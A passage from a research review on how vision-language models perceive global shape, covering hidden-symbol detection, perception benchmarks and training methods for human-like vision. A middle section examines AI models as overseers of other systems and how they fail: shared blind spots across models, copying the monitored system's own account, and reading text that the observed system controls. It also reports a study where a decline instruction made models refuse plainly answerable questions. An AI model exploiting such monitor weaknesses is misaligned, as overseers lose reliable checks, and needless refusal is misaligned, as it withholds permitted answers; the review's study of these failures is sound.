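where α_k is the weight of view *k*, z_k is the picture's vector for that view, t_jk is the entry's vector for the same view, and τ is a scaling factor. The dot product measures how similar the two vectors are. Suppose that the gate gives the blurred view a weight of 0.8 and the edge view 0.2. An entry with similarities of 0.7 and 0.1 scores 0.58 before scaling, and one with similarities of 0.3 and 0.9 scores 0.42. The first entry wins because it matches in the view that the gate trusts.

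The system reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2% on pictures it hadn't seen in training, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points over three training runs. Fixed, untrained filters reached about 60% at most, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate relied more on the blurred view when the hidden form was faint.

Two of the paper's comparisons qualify its emphasis on choosing the right view. The system still scored 89.1% when all seven views had equal weights, so the learned choice adds about four points, not much more than the variation between training runs. A version given only the original picture scored 79.5%. CLIP's unchanged encoder must therefore pass on some information that separates the harmful pictures from the harmless ones, although Hemmat and colleagues' readout couldn't identify the shapes. That information could be fairly crude, since words and symbols may differ from single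 digits in how much of the picture they cover.

Chen and Soydaner argue that reviewers can check the system's work because they can see which library entry it picked and which view it relied on. This is useful, but the network that makes the decision uses only the picture's own vectors, not the chosen entry. The system can therefore flag a picture for one reason and show the reviewer a match that had no direct part in the decision.

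The library also limits what the system can detect. A platform can add a newly discovered symbol without retraining the whole system, but the library has no entry for a symbol that nobody has catalogued, and the system did worse on families of symbols missing from its training.

### How many of the flags would be right?

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of harmful pictures that the system flags, here 95.9%. Specificity is the share of harmless pictures that it lets through, here 90.6%. The average gives both rates equal weight, but a platform receives far more harmless pictures than harmful ones.

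Suppose that 1 picture in 100 is harmful, which is probably much too high for most platforms. Of 10,000 pictures:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful pictures | 96 | 4 |
| 9,900 harmless pictures | 931 | 8,969 |

The system raises 1,027 flags, of which 96 are right:

96 / (96 + 931) = 0.09

About 9% of the flags are right, so a reviewer sees nearly ten harmless pictures for every harmful one. If only 1 picture in 1,000 is harmful, about 1% of the flags are right. At the higher rate of harmful pictures, specificity would have to be about 99% for half of the flags to be right.

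These figures depend on a specificity that may not apply to ordinary photographs. Chen and Soydaner measured it on pictures that hide harmless digits. Ordinary photographs should be easier to tell from hidden hate, so they might cause fewer false alarms. But every picture in training and testing hid something, so the system never learned to handle pictures that hide nothing. The specificity also comes from only about 180 harmless pictures, judging by the 17 false alarms among them.

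Even with many false alarms, the system could help choose which pictures need a slower check. Chen and Soydaner recommend human oversight. Deleting every flagged picture automatically would remove far more harmless pictures than harmful ones.

### Recovering the hidden form

A library doesn't help when nobody knows in advance what a picture might contain. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to draw the hidden form. The network learns from pairs of images, each a picture and a plain greyscale image of the form in it. The same form appears in many scenes, so the network learns to discard the scene. At test time, it draws its best estimate of the form from the picture alone, and an ordinary VLM then identifies what the drawing shows.

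The researchers tested this on 6,000 pictures of 50 contours (outlines of everyday things), 25 real words and 25 made-up words, each at three levels of visibility. The VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had no list to choose from, and its answer counted as correct only if it contained the right word.

| | Contours | Faintest contours | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 6.3% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Seven filtered views, majority answer | 19.4% | 2.9% | 23.0% |
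| SMSP | 33.3% | 12.7% | 63.4% |
| ControlTrace | 60.2% | 45.4% | 61.6% |

ControlTrace has a clear advantage on contours, especially faint ones. On words it did no better overall than SMSP, which needs no training. The recovery step adds about 5% to the time the VLM takes to answer.

The row for the seven filtered views isn't a fair test of the full Adaptive View Retrieval method, because Liu and colleagues left out its library and gate. But it does help interpret another of Chen and Soydaner's results. They asked a small VLM about each of the seven views of 112 pictures and reported 98.2% accuracy, compared with 17.0% for the original pictures alone. However, they counted a picture as solved if *any* of the seven answers was right, and someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which view to believe. In Liu and colleagues' test, counting any right answer gave 45.1% for contours,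 while taking the most common answer gave 19.4%.

The recovery network also depends on its training pictures. On pictures from one other image generator, ControlTrace's accuracy on contours fell to 4.8%, well below SMSP's 22.6%, though it kept its lead on three of the five generators in that comparison. A filter makes weaker assumptions about where a picture came from. All 6,000 test pictures contained a hidden form, so the 60.2% doesn't measure how often the system would report a form in a picture that has none. Anyone using it for moderation would need that rate for the calculation above.

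### What an overseer has to do

An overseer may look at screenshots of another program's work, a robot's camera feed or a pair of images to grade. It has to see the evidence, report what is there rather than what it expects, and notice when something changes. Hidden symbols test only whether it sees the evidence, and very few of the images it handles will contain one. Tests of simple visual questions are a better measure of everyday errors.

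*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 short questions that people find easy, such as counting objects, following a line or reading a distorted word. The researchers kept only questions that three people each answered correctly on their own, and removed those that a model could answer without the picture. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, solving 65.6% of the questions within three tries.

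The 65.6% score understates the models' ability on ordinary pictures, because the researchers also removed questions that models already answered reliably. But the score is also generous, because a question counts as solved if at least one of three answers is right, and an overseer has no answer key to pick the right one. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a single try would be about 22% if it got exactly one of the three answers right on every question it solved, and 65.6% if it got all three right.

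Global shape doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 89.9% of the questions on recognising shapes and 68.9% on recognising contours, compared with 45.3% on reading text and 27.5% on counting. But some failures closely resemble those in the hidden-character experiments. GPT-6 Astra called a panda made of zigzag stripes a cat twice and a tiger once, and three other leading models also failed to recognise it. Su and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the ears and stripes without putting the outline together. They present this as a description of the answers and say the benchmark doesn't isolate perception as the cause of errors.

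The shared failures make it harder to use one model to catch another's mistakes. In an earlier round of testing, all eight models failed all three tries on 461 of the questions (16.0%). If eight models with the final scores failed independently, they would all fail on only about 0.5% of the questions. The comparison is rough because the set of models changed slightly between rounds and the researchers had selected questions that models find hard. Still, checking with another company's model would add little on a question like the panda.

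*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions reliably. The benchmark has 544 text and picture questions in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text questions.

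Here too the researchers built the questions from ones that some model had failed, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use. "Visual perception" also includes counting and naming colours, so the 73% doesn't measure how often models misperceive shape.

The gap between 97% on one try and 86% on all of them matters for overseers because they make so many judgements. A monitor with a 97% chance of being right about each screenshot makes three mistakes per 100 screenshots on average, and the chance that it makes none is about 5% (0.97^100). If the same kind of screenshot causes the same mistake each time, repeating the check won't help.

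People are less reliable than models on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial understanding with questions such as which of several objects is closer or how many lie within a given distance. It reports that GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of questions about real scenes. The model scored 94.2% on questions about relations such as left and right, compared with 87.2% for people, and 85.6% on questions that involve a distance limit, compared with 71.3%. The exact differences are uncertain because the models and people answered different sets of questions. In simulated scenes, people did better than all the base models. A robot's overseer might judge distances better than a human supervisor but still fail to recognize a striped panda.

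Researchers could test whether shape causes an overseer's mistakes by giving it pairs of incidents that differ only in how the decisive object appears. In one version the object would have its usual texture and distinctive parts, and in the other only its overall form would identify it. If the overseer raised the alarm only in the first version, its knowledge of the rule couldn't be at fault. Neither HumanSightBench nor *Humanity's First Exam* has such pairs, so their scores can't be used to distinguish misperceived shapes from misunderstood questions or counting errors.

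### Reading what ought to be there

Another picture in HumanSightBench contains a jagged speech bubble with the letters "cirto". All four models that Su and colleagues examined read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries. An overseer that likewise replaces the actual letters with the word it expects could miss a forged web address that differs from the real one by a single letter.

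Liu and colleagues measured a similar effect in hidden words. They rearranged the letters of real words into meaningless strings, keeping the font the same. ControlTrace's accuracy fell by 31.8 percentage points and SMSP's by 23.2. Rearranging the letters also changes the overall shape, so expectation may not account for the whole difference. But some of the systems' success with real words probably comes from guessing a likely word from a partly legible form. Guessing improves accuracy as long as the likely word is the right one.

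Written words can also override other features of a picture. In the Stroop task, a colour word appears in ink of a different colour, such as "blue" in red. The mismatch slows people down, but they usually name the ink colour correctly. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested VLMs on such pictures. When asked for the colour of the word, most of the models gave the colour that the word names. The models were less accurate when told to ignore the written word than when given a shorter prompt that didn't mention it. The paper suggests that mentioning the word may draw attention to it.

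Similar tests can use objects instead of ink colours. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket with "skateboard" written over it. Another test combines the Chinese character for "horse" with a drawing of a different animal. This test is more relevant to global shape because the written character and the drawing are both visual forms, and the model's answer has to favour one of them. A model that answers "horse" may have recognised the drawn animal but given priority to the character. The test should also show the drawing without the character, to distinguish this from a failure to recognise the animal.

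This matters for overseers because other people, or the system under observation, may control some of the text in the picture, so a label on a box or a caption on a screen can be false.

### When the picture comes with a written account

A model that judges another system's work often receives a picture and a description of what the picture is supposed to show. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested how VLMs weigh the two. Each picture showed a marker on a ruled line, and a sentence gave the marker's position as an exact value or a range. On the critical trials, the sentence and the picture disagreed slightly. The researchers varied the picture's reliability by blurring the marker and the sentence's reliability by widening the range.

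Ignoring the text isn't the best strategy here. An ideal observer gives more weight to whichever source is more precise. In the simplest version, where both sources have normally distributed errors, the weight on the picture is

w = (1/σ_p²) / (1/σ_p² + 1/σ_t²)

where σ_p and σ_t are the typical errors of the picture and the text. If the picture's error is 0.05 and the text's is 0.10, the weight on the picture is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8.

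All six VLMs, all open models of moderate size, shifted weight between the picture and the text in the right direction as the reliability changed, but not far enough. Their shifts were between 11% and 82% as large as those of an ideal observer suited to ranges. Between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the stated value exactly or gave the middle of the stated range. A model that seems, on average, to give the picture 30% of the weight may therefore be copying the text most of the time and using the picture the rest of the time.

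An overseer with this habit would often repeat the account given by the system it is supposed to check. The experiment used positions on a line, so it shows how the models handle conflicting evidence rather than how they perceive shape.

The models did better in Xie and Alanwar's second experiment, which showed them recoloured familiar objects, such as a purple banana, and asked what colour the object was. They named the colour in the picture in 64% to 79% of cases. Using the word "banana" instead of "object" in the question lowered that rate by only 4 to 9 percentage points. Expectation had some influence, but much less than an explicit statement did in the marker task.

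The researchers also tested policies that control robot arms, with the opposite result. In one set of tasks, each arrangement of objects was always paired with the same job during training. When the researchers gave the instruction for a different job, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT still did the original job in at least 97% of trials and did the requested one in at most 1%. In scenes that had been paired with ten different jobs, it followed the new instruction 97% of the time. It had apparently learned to ignore the instruction wherever the scene alone identified the job.

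If the same applied to overseers, one trained on pictures with accurate descriptions could learn to ignore the pictures. The evidence for a general rule is mixed. In the trials where OpenVLA-OFT almost never followed the new instruction, a different policy, π0.5, followed it 28% of the time. And when Xie and Alanwar retrained a policy on pictures that each contained a coloured square indicating the task, it didn't come to rely on the square. It still followed conflicting instructions 92% of the time, almost exactly as often as a policy trained without the square. Including false descriptions in a monitor's training and tests would at least reveal whether it checks descriptions against the pictures.

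### Seeing without reporting

An overseer can also fail to report something it has detected. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three open VLMs ordinary questions about photographs, with and without an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. All three declined more often with the instruction, including on questions about plainly visible objects that they had answered without it.

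To test whether the picture still influenced the models, the researchers corrupted it and measured how much each model's preference for the first word of its reply changed. Corrupting the picture still changed this preference when the models declined to answer. This evidence is limited because the first word is then part of the refusal, so the picture may have affected how strongly the model refused without making the right answer available. The researchers' other experiment is more convincing. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that separated refusals from answers, and when they suppressed it, the models went back to giving answers based on the picture.

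Developers might add an instruction like this to reduce the false alarms in the base-rate calculation. The model might then leave out things it would otherwise have mentioned, so they need to measure missed incidents again after changing the prompt.

### Noticing a change

To compare a screen before and after an action, an overseer has to relate two images. GPT-5 missed most of the altered illusions in VI-Probe partly because it relied on remembered answers, but models can also fail to compare unfamiliar shapes. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B a reference squiggle and asked which of several lettered squiggles was the same. The correct one was a pixel-for-pixel copy, and the model picked it 41% of the time.

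A direct comparison of the model's internal vectors found the copy every time. The paper points out that this is hardly surprising for identical pixels, and it mostly confirms that the two inputs were the same. The paper gives more weight to a probe that worked from the same input as the model's own answer. This probe reached 64%, about 23 percentage points above the model's replies, so some of the information available at that stage did not reach the reply.

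The difference between the probe and the answer was almost the same for familiar shapes as for squiggles, within 2 points, so the lack of a name for squiggles doesn't seem to explain it, even though a model could match two stars by calling both "star". Qwen3-VL-8B could name the reference shape, and it always gave the right letter when the question named the shape to look for, but it often failed to combine these two skills. An overseer that does well on single pictures may therefore still miss a difference between two.

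## Training models to see more as people do

Filtered views and recovery networks compensate for a model's perception without changing it. Researchers also try to change the perception itself by altering the model's training images, teaching it human judgements, changing the training objective or redesigning the network. Nearly all of these methods improve some measure of human likeness, but a gain on one measure is often a poor predictor of gains on the others.

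### Stylised pictures and augmentation

For stylised training, Geirhos and colleagues repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the object's outline but replaced its texture with brushwork unrelated to its category, so a network could no longer identify objects by texture. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. But stylised training barely changes the Configural Shape Score.

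Augmentation, a milder change, alters the training pictures at random, for example by cropping them or shifting their colours. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* found that augmentation affects texture bias more than the choice of architecture or training objective does. Colour distortion, noise and blur make a network rely more on shape, while tight crops make it rely more on texture, presumably because a small crop often contains plenty of a cat's fur but not the whole cat.

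Neither method clearly gives a network people's preference for shape. The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes an experiment by Malhotra and colleagues in which people and networks learned to sort unfamiliar objects. People relied on shape even when texture predicted the category better, but the networks didn't. A network that favours shape only because doing so worked on its training pictures may stop favouring it when the pictures change.

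### The developmental visual diet

Newborns see a blurred, faded and nearly colourless world, and their sight takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network benefits from the same gradual development. Part of their motivation is that children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognising how parts are arranged, even after surgery. This is loose evidence, because these children miss most of early vision, not just its blurry stage.

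The researchers collected measurements of human sight from birth to 25 years and fitted a smooth curve to each of three abilities. Every training epoch (one pass through the training pictures) corresponds to an age in months, and a program degrades the pictures to match that age:

1. *Acuity.* The program blurs the picture. The width of the blur in pixels is σ = 4 × (20/600) × *w* / (100 × *x*), where *w* is the picture's width and *x* is acuity as a fraction. For a picture 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at the normal adult 20/20.
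2. *Contrast sensitivity.* The program splits the picture into waves of different widths, from broad gradients to fine detail, and deletes the weak ones. At young ages the threshold is *T* = *P* × β × (1 − *C*), where *P* is the strength of the strongest wave, *C* is contrast sensitivity as a share of its adult peak, and β sets how harsh the threshold is at birth. If β is 0.0001 and *C* has reached one half, every wave weaker than 0.00005 of the strongest disappears. At later ages the program lowers the threshold further.
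3. *Colour.* The program mixes the colour picture with a grey copy, starting from all grey and ending with full colour.

The network never sees degraded pictures in testing. Any difference from an ordinary network must therefore come from what it learned.

Lu and colleagues picked three versions from a search over schedules. The versions differ in how fast the simulated child ages and in how the contrast threshold falls. The 25 simulated years take 75 epochs at four months per epoch and 300 at one month per epoch, so the network spends much longer on low-quality images at the slower pace.

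The main results come from ResNet-50s trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The fastest schedule, DVD-P, raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy slightly, to 65.0%. The middle one, DVD-B, reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. The slowest, DVD-S, prioritizes shape over accuracy and reached 0.90, about the level of four-year-olds. The comparison with people is not exact, because the models' scores are medians across the 16 shape categories, while the adults' score of 95.9% is a pooled share.

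The effect appears in more than one network and dataset. The middle schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including two ViTs, and in networks trained without labels.

### Which part of the diet matters?

One control used the same degraded images but shuffled the simulated ages at random. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in order of age kept a clearly higher shape bias than the shuffled one. It also made more choices by shape and fewer by texture, so its higher score did not come only from a weaker response to texture. This is good evidence that the order of the images matters and that the diet is not just a new kind of augmentation.

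Lu and colleagues also tested the three abilities separately and in combination. Shape bias reached only 0.41 with immature acuity alone and 0.44 with immature acuity and colour. It reached 0.73 with immature contrast sensitivity alone, compared with 0.85 for the full diet in this experiment. They conclude that earlier work, which mostly blurred the pictures, focused on the wrong ability. In their account, strong waves carry an object's overall structure and weak ones carry mostly texture, even among the broad waves that survive a blur.

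This conclusion may be too strong. In natural pictures, fine detail is usually much weaker than broad gradients, so a threshold on strength also removes mostly fine detail. The threshold may have worked better because of contrast, or only because it removed more detail for longer than the blur did. The experiment also used only one network for each combination.

### Hidden shapes, bad weather and attacks

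A model's shape bias can rise without any improvement in its perception of global shape, so IllusionBench, which hides objects in scenes, is the more interesting test. The table shows how often each model identified the hidden shape.

| Model | Named the hidden shape |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, stylised training | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50, DVD-P | 16.4% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | 16.7% |
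| ViT-L | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, DVD-S | 36.2% |

DVD-S scored more than twice as high as any image model not trained on the diet, and it named the scene in only 20% of pictures, against roughly 60% for other models. Its internal vectors clustered by hidden shape, while those of the stylised network clustered by scene. The stylised network's high shape bias had evidently not given it the ability to recognise the hidden shapes.

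The comparison with Gemini is less meaningful. The VLMs had to pick one of 1,000 ImageNet labels, which is an odd way to use them, and the models tested are now old. DVD-S still missed nearly two-thirds of the shapes. It plausibly learned to discount the fine detail that SMSP filters out, which would help it recognize any large form, whether or not it represents how the form's parts fit together.

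The diet also made networks more robust to degraded images. As blur increased, DVD-B's accuracy on objects and faces fell roughly as human accuracy did. This is not very surprising, since the network was trained on blurred pictures. Its results on other kinds of degradation are better evidence of robustness, because the diet contains no snow or static. Across 16 types of degradation at high severity, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under quality defects such as pixelation.

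The diet also gave some protection against adversarial attacks. Accuracy rose from 11% to 39% against PGD, a standard attack, and from 17% to 40% against a simpler one. But these attacks were very weak, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Adversarial training still gave better protection against them, though the diet did better against random noise and took less than a quarter of the computing time.

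A related approach also starts training with infant-like visual input, but then switches to standard training. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* reports that networks trained this way on videos, including some from cameras worn on infants' heads, recognise objects and judge depth better than networks given standard self-supervised training. Because the early stage is only preparation, the network doesn't need to spend most of its training on poor-quality images.

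### Learning from a camera that records edges

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used recordings from a different sensor, the event camera, instead of degrading ordinary pictures. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so a moving edge registers strongly and a plain surface hardly at all. They used a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs as the teacher for an ordinary CNN. They trained this student on the original photographs, using both the correct labels and the probabilities that the teacher gave to every category.

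The student's shape bias moved well towards the human range. The student also lost less accuracy without colour, falling from 69.7% on normal photographs to 64.6% on grey ones, while the ordinary network fell from 73.9% to 62.4%. On normal photographs, however, the student was 4.2 points less accurate than the ordinary network. A student that learned only from the teacher, without correct labels, dropped to 53.5%, since the teacher was right only 48.4% of the time.

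Cutting pictures into tiles and shuffling them hurt the student more than the ordinary network, and the damage grew as the tiles got smaller. This is consistent with the student needing unbroken shapes, but small tiles also cut through short contours. Kihara and colleagues call what the student learned an "edge-based shape feature", which is probably a fair description. But edges also carry local shape, so the result doesn't establish that the student uses the whole form.

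### AligNet: learning from human judgements

The methods so far change the pictures in the hope that human-like behaviour will follow. AligNet instead trains on human behaviour. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues described it in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, November 2025). It builds on the odd-one-out task, but people can't label enough pictures to train a large model, so the researchers trained a model to imitate people's choices.

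The stand-in, or teacher, is a large version of SigLIP. Its network stays fixed. The researchers fitted only a linear formula, **x**′ = *W***x** + **b**, which stretches and shifts the vector **x** for each picture until similar vectors match what people find similar. They fitted it to the 4.7 million human choices in the THINGS collection. For three pictures, the probability that *a* and *b* form the most similar pair is

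p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

where S is the dot product of two adjusted vectors. Suppose that the similarity is 2 for hammer and nail, 1 for nail and pencil, and 0 for hammer and pencil. The pencil is then the odd one out with a probability of 67%, the hammer with 24% and the nail with 9%. Training matched these probabilities to estimates of how divided people would be, so that the teacher would also be unsure where people disagree. Its agreement with individual choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the maximum of about 67%.

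The transfer to other models takes three steps:

1. The researchers sort ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's vectors. They then draw ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
2. The teacher gives its three probabilities for every set.
3. A student model trains until its own probabilities match. A penalty keeps its weights close to their starting values, so that it doesn't forget what it knew.

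Each student was a ViT that had learned from labels, from captions or from images alone. To test them, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of set. The table gives the students' range of agreement with people's most common answer, and how well a single person agrees with the others.

| Pictures in the set | Before | After | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
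| All from the same category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Gains were largest where the categories have the least in common. The best score within a category did not change. The student models could outscore individual people on two of the three rows because the target is the answer most people gave.

The students also became unsure about the same sets as people. On the sets with very different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from below 0.2 to about 0.5. No part of the training used response times, so this is independent evidence that the students became more like people.

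Practical performance mostly improved as well. With a single labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Every model improved on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel, by up to 9.5 points. Some of these gains could come from imitating SigLIP rather than from the human judgements, since SigLIP is larger than most of the students and learned from far more data than some of them. But when an AligNet model and an unaligned one judged similarity differently, every participant agreed more often with the AligNet model.

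None of this requires better shape perception. Muttenthaler and colleagues use "global" structure to mean relations between broad concepts, such as the fact that dogs and fish are both animals. They found that an ordinary ViT represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. After the additional training, it represented lizards as closer to other animals. Relying less on texture would help with this, but so would learning that lizards and elephants are both animals, even though their outlines have little in common. GPT-5.4's scores on silhouettes and odd objects showed that shape perception and knowledge of categories don't always go together.

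The researchers also note that human judgement has flaws and varies between cultures, so perfect agreement may not be a desirable goal.

### Training with text, and losing the effect

CLIP models have a higher shape bias than models trained on labels. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found that model size alone doesn't explain this, and suggested that matching images to text is the cause. This is plausible, because captions usually name objects rather than surfaces, but CLIP's training images also differ from ImageNet's. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* found that ViTs and CoCa, a model trained on images with text, matched human response patterns better than CNNs did, but these models likewise differ from the CNNs in much more than their use of text.

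When researchers trained CLIP further to classify ImageNet photographs, its shape bias weakened, and larger input images strengthened the shift towards texture. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) argues that the link between images and text may matter more to this change than the ImageNet pictures themselves. Either way, a platform's content classifier built by fine-tuning CLIP may not keep the shape bias measured before fine-tuning.

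Fine-tuning can also make a network better than people at recognising shapes, and so less like them. Baker and colleagues retrained networks on their 3D models, using only typical views. When all the weights could change, the networks recognised unusual views accurately even from the outer contour alone, which people find hard. A ViT behaved most like people when the researchers retrained only its last layer. It then scored 95% on shapes with 3D cues and 84% on those without, compared with 92% and 87% for people.

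### Generating pictures or naming them

Most classifiers are discriminative, which means they learn only which label fits a picture. A generative model learns what pictures look like, and can classify a picture by finding the label that best explains it. Google's image generator Imagen, a generative model, once had the best published results on the standard comparison with people. Its shape bias was 99% and its error consistency was 0.31. Some researchers took this as a hint that human vision is generative too.

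Wolff and colleagues found a more mundane explanation. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They shrank the pictures to that size and enlarged them again for an open version of CLIP, which is not a generative model, and CLIP's error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Imagen's small input could therefore explain its whole advantage. They also fitted a filter to the human answers while leaving CLIP unchanged, and that filter also removed fine detail, though they had no separate pictures to check it on.

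Their result shows that comparing Imagen with a classifier can't establish a benefit from generative training, because the two models differ in too many other ways, but it doesn't rule one out. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) held everything else fixed by using a network that can both classify and generate images with the same outputs.

Such a network gives each picture a score for every label. The differences between the scores determine the label, as in any classifier. The total of their exponentials indicates how likely the picture itself is. Suppose that one picture scores 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and another scores 2 and 0. Both are cats with a probability of 88%, because the gap is 2 in each case. But the totals are e⁵ + e³ ≈ 168 and e² + e⁰ ≈ 8.4, so the network treats the first picture as about 20 times as likely to occur.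 Training then maximises

(1 − α) × (success at labelling) + α × (success at modelling pictures)

with the two parts rescaled so that neither swamps the other. At α = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at α = 1 it learns only what pictures look like. The researchers trained 11 networks along this range and ran six comparisons with people.

In all six, the most human-like network lay in between. The best α was about 0.3 for looking at the parts of a picture that people consider informative, and about 0.8 for being unsure about the same small pictures as people. It was between 0.5 and 0.6 for error consistency and for judgements of surface gloss and small distortions.

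Shape bias instead rose steadily with α and came close to 0.7. Chang Ortega and colleagues explain that a classifier can succeed by using a distinctive patch of texture, while a model of whole pictures has to favour coherent ones. They left out the α = 1 network, which never learned to name categories. The general claim that intermediate values of α work best is also a little less impressive because that network was bound to do badly on any comparison that depends on naming objects. The more informative finding is that adding generative training improved on the pure classifier every time.

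The researchers then adjusted each test picture in small steps before classifying it, using the network's estimate of what is likely. This raised shape bias further when α was 0.3 or more and had almost no effect at α = 0. They note that the adjustment weakens fine texture and preserves the overall structure. Blurring does much the same, so Wolff and colleagues' explanation could also apply here. That explanation can't easily account for the differences before the adjustment, because all the ImageNet networks in the series received the same compressed version of each picture.

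This kind of training is slow and unstable, and the networks still fell short of Imagen on error consistency. The study also didn't vary training with text, so it doesn't show whether combining the two methods would work better than using either alone.

### How CLIP changes as it learns

A model can become more human-like in one respect and less so in another during a single training run. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed an open CLIP model from its random starting weights through 65 epochs. At each stage they measured four things:

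- how accurately it labelled ordinary small pictures
- how far its accuracy fell when they added noise
- how often it chose texture over shape on cue-conflict images
- how well it matched people's ratings of how bad a distorted picture looks

Accuracy rose throughout training. The model's preference for texture, its sensitivity to noise and its agreement with people's ratings of picture quality all peaked early and then declined together, so late in training it coped better with noise but judged picture quality less as people do. Across the run, agreement with people's ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with texture preference and 0.84 with noise sensitivity.

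They suggest this happens because CLIP learns local patterns first and more abstract shapes later. A model needs the local patterns to judge a scratch or a compression artefact, but they make it harder to name an object in noise.

Any two quantities that fall over the same 65 epochs will correlate strongly, even if neither affects the other, and the study followed only one model. These correlations therefore show that the two kinds of human likeness moved in opposite directions in this model, but not that improving one must worsen the other. Some of the middle networks that Chang Ortega and colleagues tested did well on both distortions and shape bias, which hints that the trade-off isn't necessary. Still, someone who stopped CLIP's training when it agreed best with people on picture quality would get a model that relies more on texture.

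### Changing the architecture

Some researchers think that no training method will be enough to make a network see as people do if it processes each picture in a single pass from edges to label. Three proposals are common. *Recurrence* lets a layer process the same picture several times, using its earlier output. *Feedback* lets later layers influence earlier ones, so that a first guess about the whole can change how the network interprets a part. A *part-based* design represents parts and their relations explicitly. Kayyam recommends feedback and explicit parts.

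The results covered so far give little support to the idea that a brain-inspired structure is enough by itself. CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, made mistakes far more like ResNet-50's than like people's, and brain-inspired changes didn't make networks respond to Baker and Elder's "Frankensteins" as people do. For similarity judgements, Muttenthaler and colleagues used only ViTs, citing earlier work in which architecture made no significant difference.

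But the usual test is biased against recurrent networks. Wolff and colleagues explain that in the human experiments behind shape bias and error consistency, a burst of noise follows each picture to suppress recurrent processing in the visual cortex as far as possible. A recurrent network is thus compared with people whose own recurrence has been cut short, and could score worse for answering as those people would after a longer look. A fairer experiment would give people more time and check whether extra passes change a recurrent network's answers in the same way that extra time changes people's.

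Using rotary position embeddings is a less ambitious change with better evidence. A label-trained ViT that used them had more than twice the CSS of the standard version, without new training images or human data.

Letting models draw is a more distant possibility. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* proposes that people's ability to draw shapes as well as recognise them could account for some of the human behaviour that its networks failed to predict. It cites work in which letting a model draw lines and boxes on a picture substantially improved its spatial reasoning. Drawing might help a model relate distant parts, but the model could also refer back to what it had drawn, so better answers wouldn't necessarily mean better perception.

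### Which measures moved

The newer training methods have mostly tested themselves on different things:

| Method | Shape bias | Configural shape | Error consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental diet | 0.34 to between 0.70 and 0.90 | not measured | not measured | better under noise, weather and weak attacks |
| Event-camera teacher | higher | not a main test | not a main test | better under fine noise and lost colour |
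| AligNet | not a main test | not a main test | not a main test | better on new and difficult photographs |
| Part-generative training | up to nearly 0.7 | not measured | higher, but below Imagen | kept on altered pictures |

The empty space is in the column that matters most for global shape. Filling it would take little work, since Lu and colleagues have released their code, Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their models, and the object anagrams already exist.

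The developmental diet is the most interesting candidate. If DVD-S has only learned to ignore fine detail, its CSS should stay near the 16.7% of an ordinary ResNet-50, because the wolf and elephant images are made of the same pieces at every level of blur. A score near DINOv2's 61% would mean that starting training with degraded images had taught the network to use the arrangement of the pieces.

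## Should human-like perception be a training target?

The case for training models to see as people do rests on four premises:

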